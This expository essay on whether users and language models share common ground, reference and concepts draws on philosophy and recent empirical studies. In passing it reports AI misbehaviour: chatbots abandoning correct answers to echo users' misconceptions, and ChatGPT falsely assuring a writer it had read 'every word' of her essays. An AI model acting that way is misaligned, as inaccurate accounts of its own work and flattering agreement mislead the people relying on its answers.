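The coordinator's presuppositions were all true, but her prompt could still fail because it didn't give the page limit. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) distinguishes ambiguous requests, which have more than one reading, from underspecified ones, which pose a clear problem but leave out something needed to solve it. An ambiguous request's wording contains its competing readings, but nothing in an underspecified request shows that information is missing, and a model can fill in a value of its own without telling the user.

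This seems to be what usually happens. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026) examines research agents, which are models that search for sources and write up what they find. It sorts their responses to underspecified queries into three categories: "Unaware" if the answer shows no recognition that anything is missing, "Assume" if it states an assumption and carries on, and "Ask" if it puts a question to the user. For the consent form, an "Unaware" response would be a four-page version without comment, an "Assume" response would add a note that the limit is assumed to be four pages, and an "Ask" response would be a question about the limit. "Unaware" was the most common category for every agent, and agents that did notice a gap usually stated an assumption instead of asking. Stating an assumption did not reliably improve the answer, but it would at least give the coordinator something to correct.

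She might try to find gaps by running the same prompt several times and looking for differences. *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence* (2026) suggests that this often fails. In its experiments, models wrote ten programs for each of a set of underspecified coding tasks. The programs varied more on average than those for fully specified tasks, but on 50% to 73% of the underspecified tasks, depending on the model and benchmark, all ten did the same thing. If the model behaved like this with the form, the coordinator could get ten four-page versions and conclude that the rule allowed four pages.

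A user who forgets to state the goal will often notice that the work isn't done, but one who forgets a constraint is likely to receive finished work that violates it. In *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on tasks with missing or ambiguous information, an unclear goal reduced the share of tasks completed by 57 percentage points, partly because some agents stopped to ask for what they needed. An unclear constraint reduced completion by only 2 points but reduced compliance with the constraints by 73 points.

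Some of that fall in compliance was probably unavoidable, since nobody can obey an arbitrary limit they have never heard of. *Implicit Intelligence* (2026) concerns requirements that users don't state because they expect any sensible assistant to infer them. If someone says "Turn on Do Not Disturb" during a medical appointment, they may still want calls from emergency contacts to come through. Missing a requirement like this is much more clearly the assistant's mistake than missing an arbitrary limit.

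### What users expect a model to know

To decide what to leave out of a prompt, users need some idea of what information the model already has. In *Bridging the Gulf of Envisioning*, Subramonyam, Pea and colleagues (2024) define the "gulf of envisioning" as the distance between a person's initial intention and a prompt that would produce a good result. Their example is "Write a toast for Taylor." A mutual friend would know that Taylor is retiring and plays golf, but the user would have to tell a model. They thought that users have difficulty working out what the task should be, how to give the instructions, and what to expect from the output.

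Their argument drew on cognitive science and an analysis of three existing interfaces. *Envisioning* (Subramonyam and Seifert, 2025) kept the same three difficulties in a model based on records of people writing prompts. It swapped two of the names, so the "capability gap" now concerns what to expect from the output, whereas in 2024 it concerned formulating the task. Since then, many services have added memory and access to files, so a model may already have a note that Taylor plays golf. That makes prompts shorter, but it can make the user's judgement harder, because she has to remember what the service has stored.

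People also revise their expectations as they talk. In *Seeking common ground with a conversational chatbot*, Dombi, Sydorenko and Timpe-Laughlin (2025) distinguish core common ground, which people can assume before a conversation starts, from emergent common ground, which they build during it. For a language model, the core part would come mainly from training and the emergent part from the context window. In the study, 32 Hungarian students chatted with Meta's BlenderBot on three consecutive days. On the first day, 20 of them opened with only a greeting, compared with 12 on the third. On each of the later days, eight or nine referred to an earlier conversation, as in "Hi Blender, remember me?"

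BlenderBot often failed to meet the students' expectations. It told one student that it disliked snakes, later said that it loved them and kept some as pets, and a few turns after that said it disliked them again. The student ended the chat without saying goodbye, as others often did after such contradictions. BlenderBot was far weaker than current models, so its lapses are weak evidence of how they behave. The students' behaviour is more likely to carry over to current models, and it suggests that some people quickly start relying on past conversations without checking whether the model has any record of them.

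### Whether it can be common ground

Suppose the coordinator now writes that the limit is two pages, and the model replies, "Understood, two pages." Both have access to the limit in the conversation, but philosophers disagree about what else common ground requires.

One tradition defines it in terms of mental states. Bach and Harnish, whose definition the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out, held that a speaker and hearer mutually believe p if three things are true:

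1. Both believe p.
2. Both believe that both believe p.
3. Both believe that both believe that both believe p.

Other philosophers continue the series forever, which would require infinitely many beliefs. On either version, the coordinator and the model have common ground only if the model has beliefs, including beliefs about hers. *AI and World Models* (2026) likewise holds that conversation requires each person to have some understanding of the other's mental state. Anyone who shares Shanahan's doubts about whether a language model believes anything will therefore doubt that it can have common ground with a user. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) suggests that mutual knowledge and belief may not be sensible aims for people and models, although models may perform some of the acts people use to establish common ground, such as agreeing on a description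 of something.

For others, it is enough that both parties act as if the information were shared. Caulfield, in *When wrong LLM answers get you to the right information*, applies Stalnaker's account of conversation to exchanges with a model. In that account, each statement proposes something that the parties can treat as given from then on. In a conversation about equipment for his television, Caulfield pressed a model to defend its position and got useful information as a result. He thinks it doesn't matter whether the reasons it gave were the real causes of its answer. Diedrichsen (2025), in *Common ground in artificial intelligence applications*, argues that developers have built home and mobile assistants around the idea of common ground. This approach also makes sense only if we can apply the idea without settling what machines believe.

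Stalnaker gives this side some support, because he defined common ground in terms of acceptance instead of belief. People accept a proposition when they treat it as true, and they can do this without believing it, for example when they adopt a working hypothesis. But he also required the acceptance to be mutual, and he thought it normally amounts to belief. Anyone who applies his account to a model has to explain why acceptance without belief could be the normal case.

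A different approach defines common ground in terms of commitments. If Fred tells Wilma "I'll mow the lawn" and she accepts, he has made a commitment to her, whatever he privately believes about his chances of doing it. Similarly, the coordinator can object if the model promises two pages and delivers four. This avoids the question of belief but raises the question of who is committed. The coordinator can demand a correction from the model, but if the mistake delays the trial, only people or organisations can be held responsible.

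Even the "as if" standard is harder to meet than it looks, because a party that acts as if information were shared has to treat it differently from information that it merely has. The clinic's model, for example, would have to use the new closing time without assuming that the patient had seen it. The context set can't represent this difference, because Betty's separate emails and her joint message could leave the same worlds open.

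Sterken and Kirkpatrick call a model conversationally aligned if it follows human practices for handling context. They list 11 requirements, including keeping track of the common ground, noticing when it has broken down, and letting users ask what the model is assuming. In their view, a prompt has to serve as both an utterance and a substitute for the context that two people would build together. They doubt that current designs can fully meet this standard, partly because models treat the opening prompt as a fixed frame for the rest of the conversation. The fixed-frame claim seems too strong, since on their own description a model reprocesses the earlier turns with each new message. The coordinator can write "Ignore the rule, I misread it", and a competent model will adjust.

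Their dilemma about memory is more convincing. A model that loses earlier parts of a conversation may contradict itself, but one that keeps everything may mix up matters that should stay separate. For example, it might answer a question about a bill with advice about a software fault the customer mentioned earlier.

*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) reports a related problem in personal agents, which can act for a user over months. In one scenario, the assistant proposes to decline future cold sales pitches without asking. The user accepts in one version of the history and moves on without answering in another. When a sales pitch arrives weeks later, the assistant should decline it in the first version and ask the user in the second. The researchers built 160 scenarios and gave an agent credit for one only if it acted correctly in both versions,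 so an agent that always acted or always asked would score zero.

With the full history, the four models they tested got between 3% and 14% of these pairs right. The best result with any memory system was 23%. Giving the agents more of the content of past proposals without recording whether the user had accepted them often made the agents do worse. With one memory system, Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash went from carrying out 26% of ignored proposals to 53%. The models were fast, inexpensive versions, and larger ones might do better. But the low scores with the full history show that access to the conversation was not enough. When Chen and colleagues labelled each proposal as accepted or not, Qwen's score rose to 34% and DeepSeek's to 41%, so both still got at least one version wrong in most pairs.

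## Whether the model's words refer to what the user's words refer to

A sentence that two parties accept adds to their common ground only if its words refer to the same things for both of them. Suppose a man in Leeds asks a model, "Can I keep paraffin in a kitchen cupboard?" and the model answers, "Yes, it keeps for years." In Britain, "paraffin" means a liquid fuel for lamps and heaters, which Americans call kerosene, but in the United States it means a wax for making candles. The answer is good advice about the wax but dangerous advice about the fuel.

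Sharing a language therefore takes more than producing the same strings. In *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, Mandelkern and Linzen (2023) adapt an example from the philosopher Hilary Putnam to show what else it might take. Ants at a picnic happen to leave a trail in the sand that looks like "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a logic student called Luke texts the same sentence. Luke has said something false about the Italian mathematician Giuseppe Peano, since Kurt Gödel proved this, but the ants haven't said anything about anyone. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model that writes the sentence is more like Luke or more like the ants.

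### How words get their reference

Semantic externalists hold that what a word refers to depends partly on the speaker's community and surroundings, not just on the speaker's idea of it. They argue for this mostly with thought experiments.

Putnam imagined Twin Earth, a planet just like ours except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is a different compound, XYZ, instead of H₂O. Before anyone on either planet knows chemistry, speakers on both have the same beliefs about what they call "water", such as that it is clear, falls as rain and is drinkable. Yet the word refers to H₂O on Earth and to XYZ on Twin Earth. An Earth traveller who pointed at a Twin Earth river and said "That's water" would be mistaken, even if nobody could tell.

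Saul Kripke made a similar point about names. In his simplified picture, someone names a thing, and the name passes from speaker to speaker in a chain that leads back to the thing. Suppose Luke has read only one line about Peano, and it wrongly credits Peano with Gödel's proof. Luke's only substantive belief about Peano fits Gödel, but when Luke uses the name "Peano", he still refers to Peano, because the chain leads back to Peano.

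In 1979, Tyler Burge described a patient who tells his doctor that his arthritis has spread to his thigh. Arthritis affects only the joints, so the patient is wrong, and he accepts this when the doctor explains. Burge then imagined the same man, with the same bodily history, in a community that also uses "arthritis" for certain ailments outside the joints. His remark could be true there, even though the only difference is how other people use the word.

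### Whether a model belongs to the community

Mandelkern and Linzen apply these ideas to language models. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Luke's word "Peano" refers to Peano, although Luke has never met him, couldn't pick him out, and has a false belief about what he did.
2. So reference doesn't require experience of the thing, accurate beliefs about it, or an ability to recognise it.
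3. Luke can refer to Peano because he belongs to a community whose use of the name traces back to Peano.
4. If a model belongs to that community, its word "Peano" refers to Peano too.
5. Models plausibly do belong, since they speak and interact in linguistically ordinary ways.

Mandelkern and Linzen address the common objection that models receive only strings of symbols, which can't by themselves determine what they refer to. They reply that the strings in the training text have histories. People who wrote about Peano were referring to him, even if the model has no way of finding that out. According to *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), the philosopher Koch similarly argued in 2025 that text from a model can inherit reference from its training data, at least for proper names and some general terms.

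If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, a model's lack of direct experience doesn't stop its words from referring. The acquaintance with a subject that Peirce's condition of collateral experience requires could then rest on what other people have seen. Mandelkern and Linzen support their view with the story of Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and has contact with the world only through a screen of text. If he learned to send competent messages, most people would probably say that he had joined their speech community and could refer to Peano. But Izzy is a person, and one of his messages, "Get me out of here!", expresses a want. His story shows that isolation needn't prevent reference, but not that something without wants or intentions could refer.

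The fifth premise is the weakest, and Mandelkern and Linzen don't claim to have proved it. Fluent English is excellent evidence that a person belongs to a community of English speakers, because people learn a language by living among its speakers. But a model's fluency may show only that developers trained it on what those speakers wrote.

A model's readiness to accept correction is poor evidence for the fifth premise, because models often defer, but not always to the right person. Burge's patient defers to his doctor, and Putnam thought that ordinary speakers who can't tell an elm from a beech still refer to elms because they defer to experts. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić, 2026) cites research in which chatbots abandoned correct answers when users challenged them and repeated the users' misconceptions. A model that agrees with Burge's patient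 that he has arthritis in his thigh is deferring to him instead of to the doctors. This doesn't refute the fifth premise, since people also flatter each other without their words losing their reference.

### The case for requiring intentions

In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) argue that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if whoever produced them had the right intentions. They also argue that language models have no such intentions, and conclude that the models' outputs are meaningless.

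To support the first premise, Hattiangadi and Schoubye describe a woman called Sita who sees something stuck in a window, takes it for an animal and says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Everyone else can see that it is a piece of sports equipment and assumes she means that. Most people would judge her statement false. If so, her intention determined what "bat" meant, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret it differently. The speaker's intended comparison also seems to settle what "tall" means, since a boy of 130 cm is tall for a five-year-old but short for a human being. They extend the point to every word, because any string could belong to countless possible languages and something has to determine which one the speaker is using.

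These intentions needn't be conscious. It may be enough that a thought about the flying mammal led Sita to say "bat".

They also point out that, for Kripke, people who pick up a name must intend it to refer to whatever it referred to for the person they learned it from. Someone who hears "Napoleon" and decides to use it as a name for a pet aardvark doesn't meet this condition. So contact with the community's text would not be enough for a model, which would also need a deferential intention, meaning an intention to go along with the community's use. Mandelkern and Linzen anticipate this objection. They allow that reference may require an implicit intention to conform, of the kind a child could have, and leave open whether models can have one.

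Hattiangadi and Schoubye support the second premise by describing how models work. Tokens often don't match units of meaning, and the token for "bat" has the same numerical encoding whether the text is about caves or cricket. Training rewards the model only for predicting tokens. If someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she remembers facts about the subway and says what she believes, whereas a model calculates which token is likely to come next.

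The point about encoding holds only for the first step of processing. Stone and Stojnić explain that a model then represents each occurrence of a word using the text around it. During training, it learns to represent "racket" near "tennis" and "serve" differently from "racket" near "din" and "banging". A trained model therefore generally has different internal states for the two senses. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that being in one of these states isn't the same as intending anything.

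The point about training doesn't establish the second premise either, though the premise could be true. Bonard (2024), in *Can AI and humans genuinely communicate?*, notes that a system trained only to complete text might develop other goals, since working out what writers intended could be an effective way to predict what they will write next. He claims only that the training objective doesn't rule out such goals.

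### Meaning without intentions

Stone and Stojnić agree that chatbots probably lack communicative intentions, but they think chatbots' words are meaningful anyway. In their view, this follows from an ordinary theory of human language, because people's words don't need intentions behind them to be meaningful either.

Much of their evidence comes from mistakes. Suppose a quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae but says "Rats belong to the family Felidae." She has said something false and loses the point, although she never intended to use the word "rats". In another case, a doctor means to text his child "Don't forget the test at 4pm" but sends it to a nurse. If the nurse then tests a patient, she can fairly say that she was following instructions.

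In Stone and Stojnić's account, the word a person produces depends on which item the person's language system selected. The word gets its meaning from the conventions attached to it and its identity from its history. The "racket" used in tennis and the "racket" that means noise are different words because the first goes back through French and Latin to an Arabic word for the palm of the hand, while the second began as an English imitation of a sound. A chatbot also selects items that it acquired from people's use of words, so its words carry their ordinary meanings. Stone and Stojnić compare this to a chess program, whose outputs count as moves even though the program doesn't intend to follow the rules.

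This account explains Sita's mistake at least as well as the appeal to intentions does. She selected the word for the animal, so what she said was false. The two explanations differ only when the selection goes wrong, and in that case the verdict on "rats" supports Stone and Stojnić.

But the contestant was trying to speak English, and the doctor intended his message for somebody. Their mistakes show only that a speaker doesn't have to intend each word. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think there are no intentions behind a model's words, and the two examples don't show that such words could be meaningful. The chess program is a closer comparison, though a sceptic will say its outputs are moves only because people decided to treat them as moves. Stone and Stojnić could answer that people treat a chatbot's output as English just as readily.

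Words such as "she" and "that" are harder for Stone and Stojnić to explain, because conventional meaning alone doesn't determine who "she" is. They argue that linguistic rules settle this too. One of their examples is "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People tend to hear "her" as a mistaken reference to Reagan, even though Thatcher would make much better sense. If hearers only looked for what the speaker intended, they should easily choose Thatcher. Stone and Stojnić conclude that the parallel between the two clauses makes the pronoun refer to Reagan.

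This dispute also affects universes of discourse in the logical sense. Hattiangadi and Schoubye include words such as "every" among those that depend on the speaker's intentions. Suppose a nurse uploads a list of patients and a model tells her that every patient has been tested. Hattiangadi and Schoubye would say there is no fact about which patients the sentence covers. Stone and Stojnić think linguistic rules govern context-sensitive words quite generally. Under those rules, the sentence would presumably cover the patients on the list, since they are the most prominent in the conversation. That seems closer to how a nurse would treat the answer, because she could check it against the list and find it true or false.

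### A name the model has just invented

A photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare refers to Shakespeare, although the photocopier has no intentions. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2024) argues that much of what models write could be meaningful in the same derivative way. The words get their meanings from the source text, and the model combines them in a way that reliably keeps the text intelligible, so even a new sentence can inherit its meaning from what people wrote.

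Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a model isn't sensitive to intelligibility. If the English-speaking world had used the same sentences with very different meanings, the model would have learned the same parameters and produced the same output. But people in that world would still have understood the training text and the output, so the example changes what the text means without making it unintelligible. An externalist can say that the output would have referred to different things, as "water" does on Twin Earth.

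A name the model has just invented is a harder case, because it has no earlier use to inherit its reference from. Lederman and Mahowald call this the novel reference problem. They asked GPT-4 to choose a historical person, make up an unrelated name, and give true facts about the person under that name. It described "Marion Starlight", who wrote a famous pamphlet defending the rights of the third estate, became increasingly paranoid, was involved in the Committee of Public Safety, and died in the Thermidorian Reaction that ended the Reign of Terror. They take Starlight to be Robespierre.

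If the name refers to Robespierre, a simple explanation is that the model intended it to. According to interpretationism, a view in the philosophy of mind, a system has beliefs and intentions if attributing them explains its behaviour well. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that anyone who gives interpretationism some chance of being true should treat such cases as evidence that models have intentions. They also consider whether the reference could come from the user, who asked for a new name and intends it to stand for whoever the text describes. They reply that the name would still seem to refer to Robespierre if a random process had generated the same prompt.

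This is one example from an old model, and the description doesn't fit Robespierre as precisely as it seems to. The famous pamphlet sounds more like the work of the abbé Sieyès, who survived the Revolution. Saint-Just also sat on the Committee and was guillotined on the same day as Robespierre. If the model's answers to further questions consistently described Marion Starlight as a lawyer from Arras, as Robespierre was, the idea that the name referred to him would explain more of the model's behaviour.

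The theories disagree about this case. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's argument implies that the name refers to nobody and that a user who guesses Robespierre is only playing along. Stone and Stojnić think the name refers to Robespierre and that this requires no intention. They imagine a friend who plays the same game while trying to describe Paul Barras, gets the history wrong, and produces text about Robespierre instead. The argument from community membership doesn't settle the case, because no community has ever used the name. To cover it, Mandelkern and Linzen would have to explain whether a model can introduce a name as well as pass one on.

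### A pet's name and a word with two communities

Suppose a user has an aardvark called Napoleon and types, "Napoleon hasn't touched his ants since Sunday. Should I call the vet?" The model's training text contains very many references to the emperor and probably none to this aardvark.

This is a problem for any theory that ties reference only to training. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever have proposed that a system can denote the dominant source of the information it received in training. Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that, on this view, a model giving a man called Muhammad his credit score might be referring to the boxer Muhammad Ali. Lederman and Mahowald avoid this by counting the prompt as part of the model's source text, so that "Napoleon" in the reply can take its reference from the user's sentence. Mandelkern and Linzen could say much the same, since Luke needed only one line of text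 to start referring to Peano. For Stone and Stojnić, the aardvark's name and the emperor's are different words with the same spelling, and the model has to recognise that the user has introduced the aardvark's. A reply about vets would suggest that the model has recognised this.

The word "paraffin" has two established uses, both well represented in the training text. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many speech communities and that this could make it very indeterminate what its words refer to, although they think the same is true of people on a smaller scale. Hattiangadi and Schoubye discuss the word "boot", which means footwear in Canada but can also mean the luggage space of a car in Britain. They hold that the speaker's intention determines which variety of English is in use. On that view, if the model had no such intention, there would be no fact about whether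 its answer to the man in Leeds was about wax or fuel.

Stone and Stojnić would look at which word the model selected. If the answer continues "You can melt it in a double boiler", the model almost certainly selected the American word. But if the answer stops after "Yes, it keeps for years", the model's internal state might not clearly favour either word, and their theory might not settle which one it used. So all of these views except the one that requires intentions can explain how the model's word could refer to the man's fuel, but none of them guarantees that it does.

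### Whether a language shared in advance is needed

The argument so far has been about whether the model already belongs to the user's language community. Davidson, in *A Nice Derangement of Epitaphs* (1986), argues that communication doesn't depend on a language both parties learned beforehand. The title is a line spoken by Mrs Malaprop, a character in a Sheridan play, who means "a nice arrangement of epithets". People understand her, although no dictionary gives her words those meanings.

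Davidson explains this by distinguishing two "theories", or systematic ways of interpreting someone's words. A hearer's prior theory is how the hearer is prepared in advance to interpret the speaker, and the passing theory is how the hearer actually interprets the words on that occasion. The speaker's prior theory is what the speaker believes the hearer's prior theory to be, and the speaker's passing theory is the one the speaker intends the hearer to use. Communication succeeds to the extent that their passing theories coincide, even if the prior theories they learned in advance were quite different. The passing theory they end up sharing is too specific to the occasion for them to have learned it beforehand. Davidson concludes that "there is no such thing as a language", if a language is anything like what many philosophers and linguists have supposed.

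According to Lepore and Ludwig, the philosopher Michael Dummett objected that this conclusion would undercut Davidson's own programme in the philosophy of language, though they add that Dummett and Davidson often seemed to misunderstand each other. But the claim about malapropisms doesn't depend on this conclusion. Davidson also accepts that standard usage is often the best guide available, as when somebody orders coffee from a stranger.

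In this account, the man in Leeds and the model need only converge on "paraffin" as lamp fuel for the length of their exchange. The model would have to do several things:

- It would have to pick up clues, such as a mention of a lamp.
- It would have to apply the interpretation throughout its answer, so that paraffin is now a liquid that gives off flammable vapour.
- It would have to drop the interpretation when someone in Ohio asks about candles.
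- When replying, it would have to choose words that this particular user will take in the right way.

Current models often meet the first two requirements. They cope easily with typing errors and can follow a user who announces a new meaning for a word. The last requirement is more controversial, because the speaker's passing theory is the one the speaker *intends* the hearer to use. Davidson's account doesn't require a shared language, but it still requires intentions, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye could accept it and still deny that a model can take part. Someone who wanted to apply the account to models anyway might require only that a model's choice of words vary reliably with how users are likely to understand them.

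Agreement between a user and a model on what a word means isn't always enough, because an answer that the user will act on often has to fit other people's usage too. If Burge's patient and a model both use "arthritis" for the pain in his thigh, they may understand each other perfectly. But if he then buys a medicine because it is labeled for arthritis, the word on the label has the meaning doctors give it.

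### What genuine communication would require

Bonard asks what more it would take for a person and a model to communicate in the way people do. In the broad sense common in biology, communication is any exchange of information in which both the sending and the receiving are designed for that purpose, so a chatbot that answers a question correctly has communicated. Following the philosopher Paul Grice, Bonard is interested in a stricter sense, which requires people to recognise each other's openly displayed intentions. Suppose Ludo wants a detective to suspect Merel of murder. If he secretly leaves Merel's handkerchief at the scene, he hasn't told the detective anything, because his intention is hidden. He would be communicating in the stricter sense if he looked the detective in the eye and threw the handkerchief down in front of him.

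Bonard lists six abilities that this kind of communication seems to need:

- meaning something by a sign
- mastering the principles that people follow in conversation, such as being relevant and informative
- sharing common ground
- mastering the literal meanings of words and sentences
- inferring what someone means beyond the literal meaning
- having the relevant concepts

He presents them as open questions, because theories differ about what each one involves. Researchers would first decide what an ability consists of, then find or design tests for it and give them to a model. Results like those of humans would count as evidence that the model can genuinely communicate. Researchers wouldn't need to understand the model's inner workings, just as nobody needs to understand the brain to know that people communicate.

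However, a model can pass a test without having the ability it is meant to measure. Bonard cites BERT, an early language model that seemed to match humans on a test of language understanding but did very poorly when researchers changed the wording slightly, because it had been relying on keywords. Tests with varied wording and unfamiliar material reduce this risk. A deeper difficulty is that some communication, such as comforting a grieving friend, might require feelings, and behavioural tests may never show whether a model has any. The results Bonard discusses date from 2023 or earlier and are weak evidence about current models, but his method doesn't depend on them.

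### What this means for someone relying on an answer

Leighton, in *Do LLMs Speak?*, argues that people can reach useful conclusions about models before philosophers agree on a theory of meaning. Most of the rival theorists accept that models help people coordinate, support inferences and respond to correction, but they disagree about what else genuine language use requires. The theories still suggest different ways of treating an answer.

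If Mandelkern and Linzen are right, the answer given to the man in Leeds may refer to real things, but this gives him no reason to believe it. Luke's message, for example, referred to Peano and was false. On their view, reference is easy to achieve, so a well-formed answer that uses real names could still be wrong about everything it names.

If Hattiangadi and Schoubye are right, the model's answer to the man is meaningless. On their view, users give the output an "ersatz" meaning by pretending that a competent speaker produced it, and should choose the interpretation likely to benefit them most. This works well for an answer saying that a bat is a mammal that can fly, because it would be absurd if "bat" meant sports equipment. It works less well for the answer about paraffin, because the man will naturally read it as being about fuel and it won't look absurd. Yet if the model produced it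 from patterns in text about wax, it is unreliable as advice about fuel. So even if the output is meaningless, he needs to consider where it came from before deciding how to read it.

Stone and Stojnić hold that the user has a meaningful sentence that he can call false, but they insist that saying so doesn't endorse the sentence. They discuss a 2025 exchange in which ChatGPT assured the writer Amanda Guinzburg that it was reading "every word" of her essays when it hadn't retrieved them. Her complaint makes sense only if the sentence meant what it appeared to mean. Leighton adds that responding to norms is different from owning them. A model may correct a mistake when a user points it out, but it doesn't stand behind its claims as a responsible speaker would.

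Bonard's criteria matter most when a user draws conclusions from what an answer leaves out. In one of his examples, Adrien asks Pauline whether Joe brought beer to the party, and she replies, "He forgot his wallet." Adrien expects her reply to be relevant, so he infers that there is no beer. Similarly, the man in Leeds may infer that there is no danger of fire because the answer doesn't mention it. That inference would be sensible if he were talking to a British hardware dealer. With a model, it is sensible only if the model reliably mentions such dangers and has taken "paraffin" to mean fuel. Adding "for my lamp" to the question would make an answer about wax much less likely, whichever theory of reference is true.

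## Whether user and model have the same concepts

Suppose a woman types "I have a headache" to a medical chatbot. If the chatbot's words refer to anything, its word "headache" presumably refers to headaches, just as hers does. But she knows what a headache feels like, whereas the chatbot has only what people have written about headaches. Whether they have the same concept depends on whether that requires only referring to the same thing or also knowing what it feels like.

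### Content, cognitive significance and conception

Philosophers of mind separate three respects in which concepts can match or differ:

- **Content** is what a concept refers to. The woman's concept and the chatbot's have the same content if both refer to headaches.
- **Cognitive significance** is how a concept presents its object to the thinker. Two concepts have the same cognitive significance if the thinker finds it obvious, without working anything out, that they refer to the same thing.
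- A **conception** is the body of belief and examples that someone attaches to a concept.

Any two people have somewhat different conceptions of headaches. A neurologist may know of dozens of causes and a patient may know of two, but they can discuss the patient's headache because both are thinking about the same thing.

Differences in cognitive significance are rarer and harder to spot. In an example from the philosopher Brian Loar, two people are watching a man interviewed on television. They also see him on the train every morning, but don't realise he is the same man. One says "He is a stockbroker", meaning the man on television, and the other takes this to be about the man on the train. The listener has misunderstood, although both are thinking of the same person. Similarly, if a user mentions that her sister takes warfarin, a blood thinner, and later asks what Anna can take for a headache,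 a chatbot that doesn't realise Anna is the sister might suggest aspirin, which would raise her risk of bleeding.

### Why a text predictor might lack the concept

In 2021, when GPT-3 was the best-known language model, a philosophical argument about medical chatbots concluded that they could share our concepts but GPT-3 could not. It runs roughly as follows:

1. To have the concept of a headache, a system needs internal states that represent headaches.
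2. What those states represent depends on the information the system needs for its job, meaning the performance its makers built or trained it to produce.
3. The chatbot's job is to work out what is wrong with people and recommend care, so it needs information about headaches.
4. GPT-3's job was to continue text in a likely way, so it needed information only about words.
5. The chatbot can therefore represent headaches, but GPT-3 could represent only the word "headache".

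The chatbot would also need to be able to recombine what it represents. If it can represent that an ankle is swollen and that a calf is red, it must be able to represent that the calf is swollen. If it meets these conditions, an externalist can add that its concept gets its content from the community's word, however strange its conception is.

A chatbot is a strange case of partial understanding. Unlike most people who only partly understand headaches, it may have excellent textbook information about them but no experience of pain. But experience doesn't seem necessary for understanding a word. Helen Keller lost her sight and hearing in infancy, learned English, earned a degree and wrote books, and it would be odd to insist that she couldn't understand "red". A critic could reply that Keller had a body and other senses, so her conception of red was much closer to a sighted person's than a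 chatbot's could be. That is true, but a difference in conception leaves open whether the content is the same.

GPT-3's score of 64% on a trivia test suggests an obvious objection to step 4. If GPT-3 could answer that Richard I was king before John, it seems to have had information about kings. Defenders of the argument can reply that it needed only the information that sentences like "John succeeded Richard I" are common. They can also reply that only the job that shaped a system determines what it represents, and that people found they could use GPT-3 to answer trivia only after it was trained, as they use screwdrivers to open tins of paint.

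Step 4 is still doubtful, because using information about the world may be the best way to predict text. Someone predicting how a case report continues will do better if they can work out what is wrong with the patient. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) cites studies that recovered the state of a board game and the locations of places from the internal activity of language models. If a model computes where the pieces are to predict the next move, it is hard to see why the state it uses would represent only words.

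In this argument, today's models are also closer to the chatbot than to GPT-3, because developers train them further on tasks. When an automatic check runs a program the model has written, the score depends on what the program does, so this training selects for information about files and numbers as well as about text. The case is less clear for headaches, because people or other models usually score medical answers by reading them, and the score can rise without anyone's headache improving. Over thousands of cases, this scoring should still select for information about headaches, because a competent doctor approves of advice because it suits the patient described. This is a reply to the sceptical objection that the model's job is still to produce text, only now text that a doctor would approve of. The reply is weaker wherever the raters can't tell correct advice from advice that merely sounds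 correct.

### How much people's own concepts differ

People don't agree perfectly with each other about concepts, so perfect agreement is the wrong standard for a model. For *Latent Diversity in Human Concepts* (2023), Marti, Wu and colleagues recruited 1,799 people in the United States, gave each of them one animal or one politician as a target, and asked 36 questions such as "Which is more similar to a finch, a whale or a penguin?" Participants saw each question twice and gave the same answer 88% of the time, so most of the answers weren't guesses.

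The researchers grouped people who answered similarly, using a statistical method that favours fewer groups unless the data justify more. They found between 5 and 13 groups for each animal and between 9 and 19 for each politician. The chance that two randomly chosen people belonged to the same group was between 14% and 70% for animals and between 13% and 33% for politicians.

Participants also guessed how many people out of 100 would give the same answer as they had. They typically said about two thirds, almost regardless of the true number. Even people whose answer was rare tended to think they were in the majority.

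A second experiment, in which 1,000 people answered questions like "Is a finch smart?", found a similar number of groups. Nearly everyone agreed that seals are slippery and have no feathers, but people disagreed about whether seals are graceful. Marti and colleagues point out that some of this disagreement could be about what "graceful" means.

The study describes its groups as different concepts. In this report's terms, they are different conceptions, since all the participants were presumably thinking of finches when they read "finch". The results show that people can talk about the same animals with quite different conceptions of them, and that they rarely notice. Someone who assumes that two thirds of strangers see things their way may well assume that a chatbot does too, although the study didn't test this.

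### How close models come to human conceptions

A fair comparison of models with people must test whether a model differs from a person more than another person does. Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) made this comparison for about 4,400 words in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They gave four models the same instructions that people had received in two large rating studies. Some questions were about features such as how exciting a word is or how easily it brings an image to mind. Others were about the senses and the body, such as how much one experiences a flower by smelling it or through actions of the torso.

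The table shows on how many features the tests found no sign that a model resembled individual people less than they resembled each other.

| Model | Features not tied to a sense or movement (of 7) | Sensory features (of 6) | Movement features (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The models matched people less well on questions more closely tied to the body. Models trained on images as well as text, such as GPT-4 and Gemini, came closer to people on features related to vision. But GPT-4 probably differed from GPT-3.5 in many other ways, so it's hard to say how much of its lead came from images. In *Refining the multimodality of semantic representations*, a commentary on the study, Ciaccio and Rinaldi (2025) stress that people acquire concepts both from language and from seeing, tasting and handling things.

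These four models are old, and the gap may be partly due to missing data. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* describes later research in which training a model on some of the human ratings substantially improved its performance. Such a model has learned more about what people report, which it can do without smelling anything. That would be enough for many purposes. For example, a chatbot that can predict how people describe a migraine can ask sensible questions about one.

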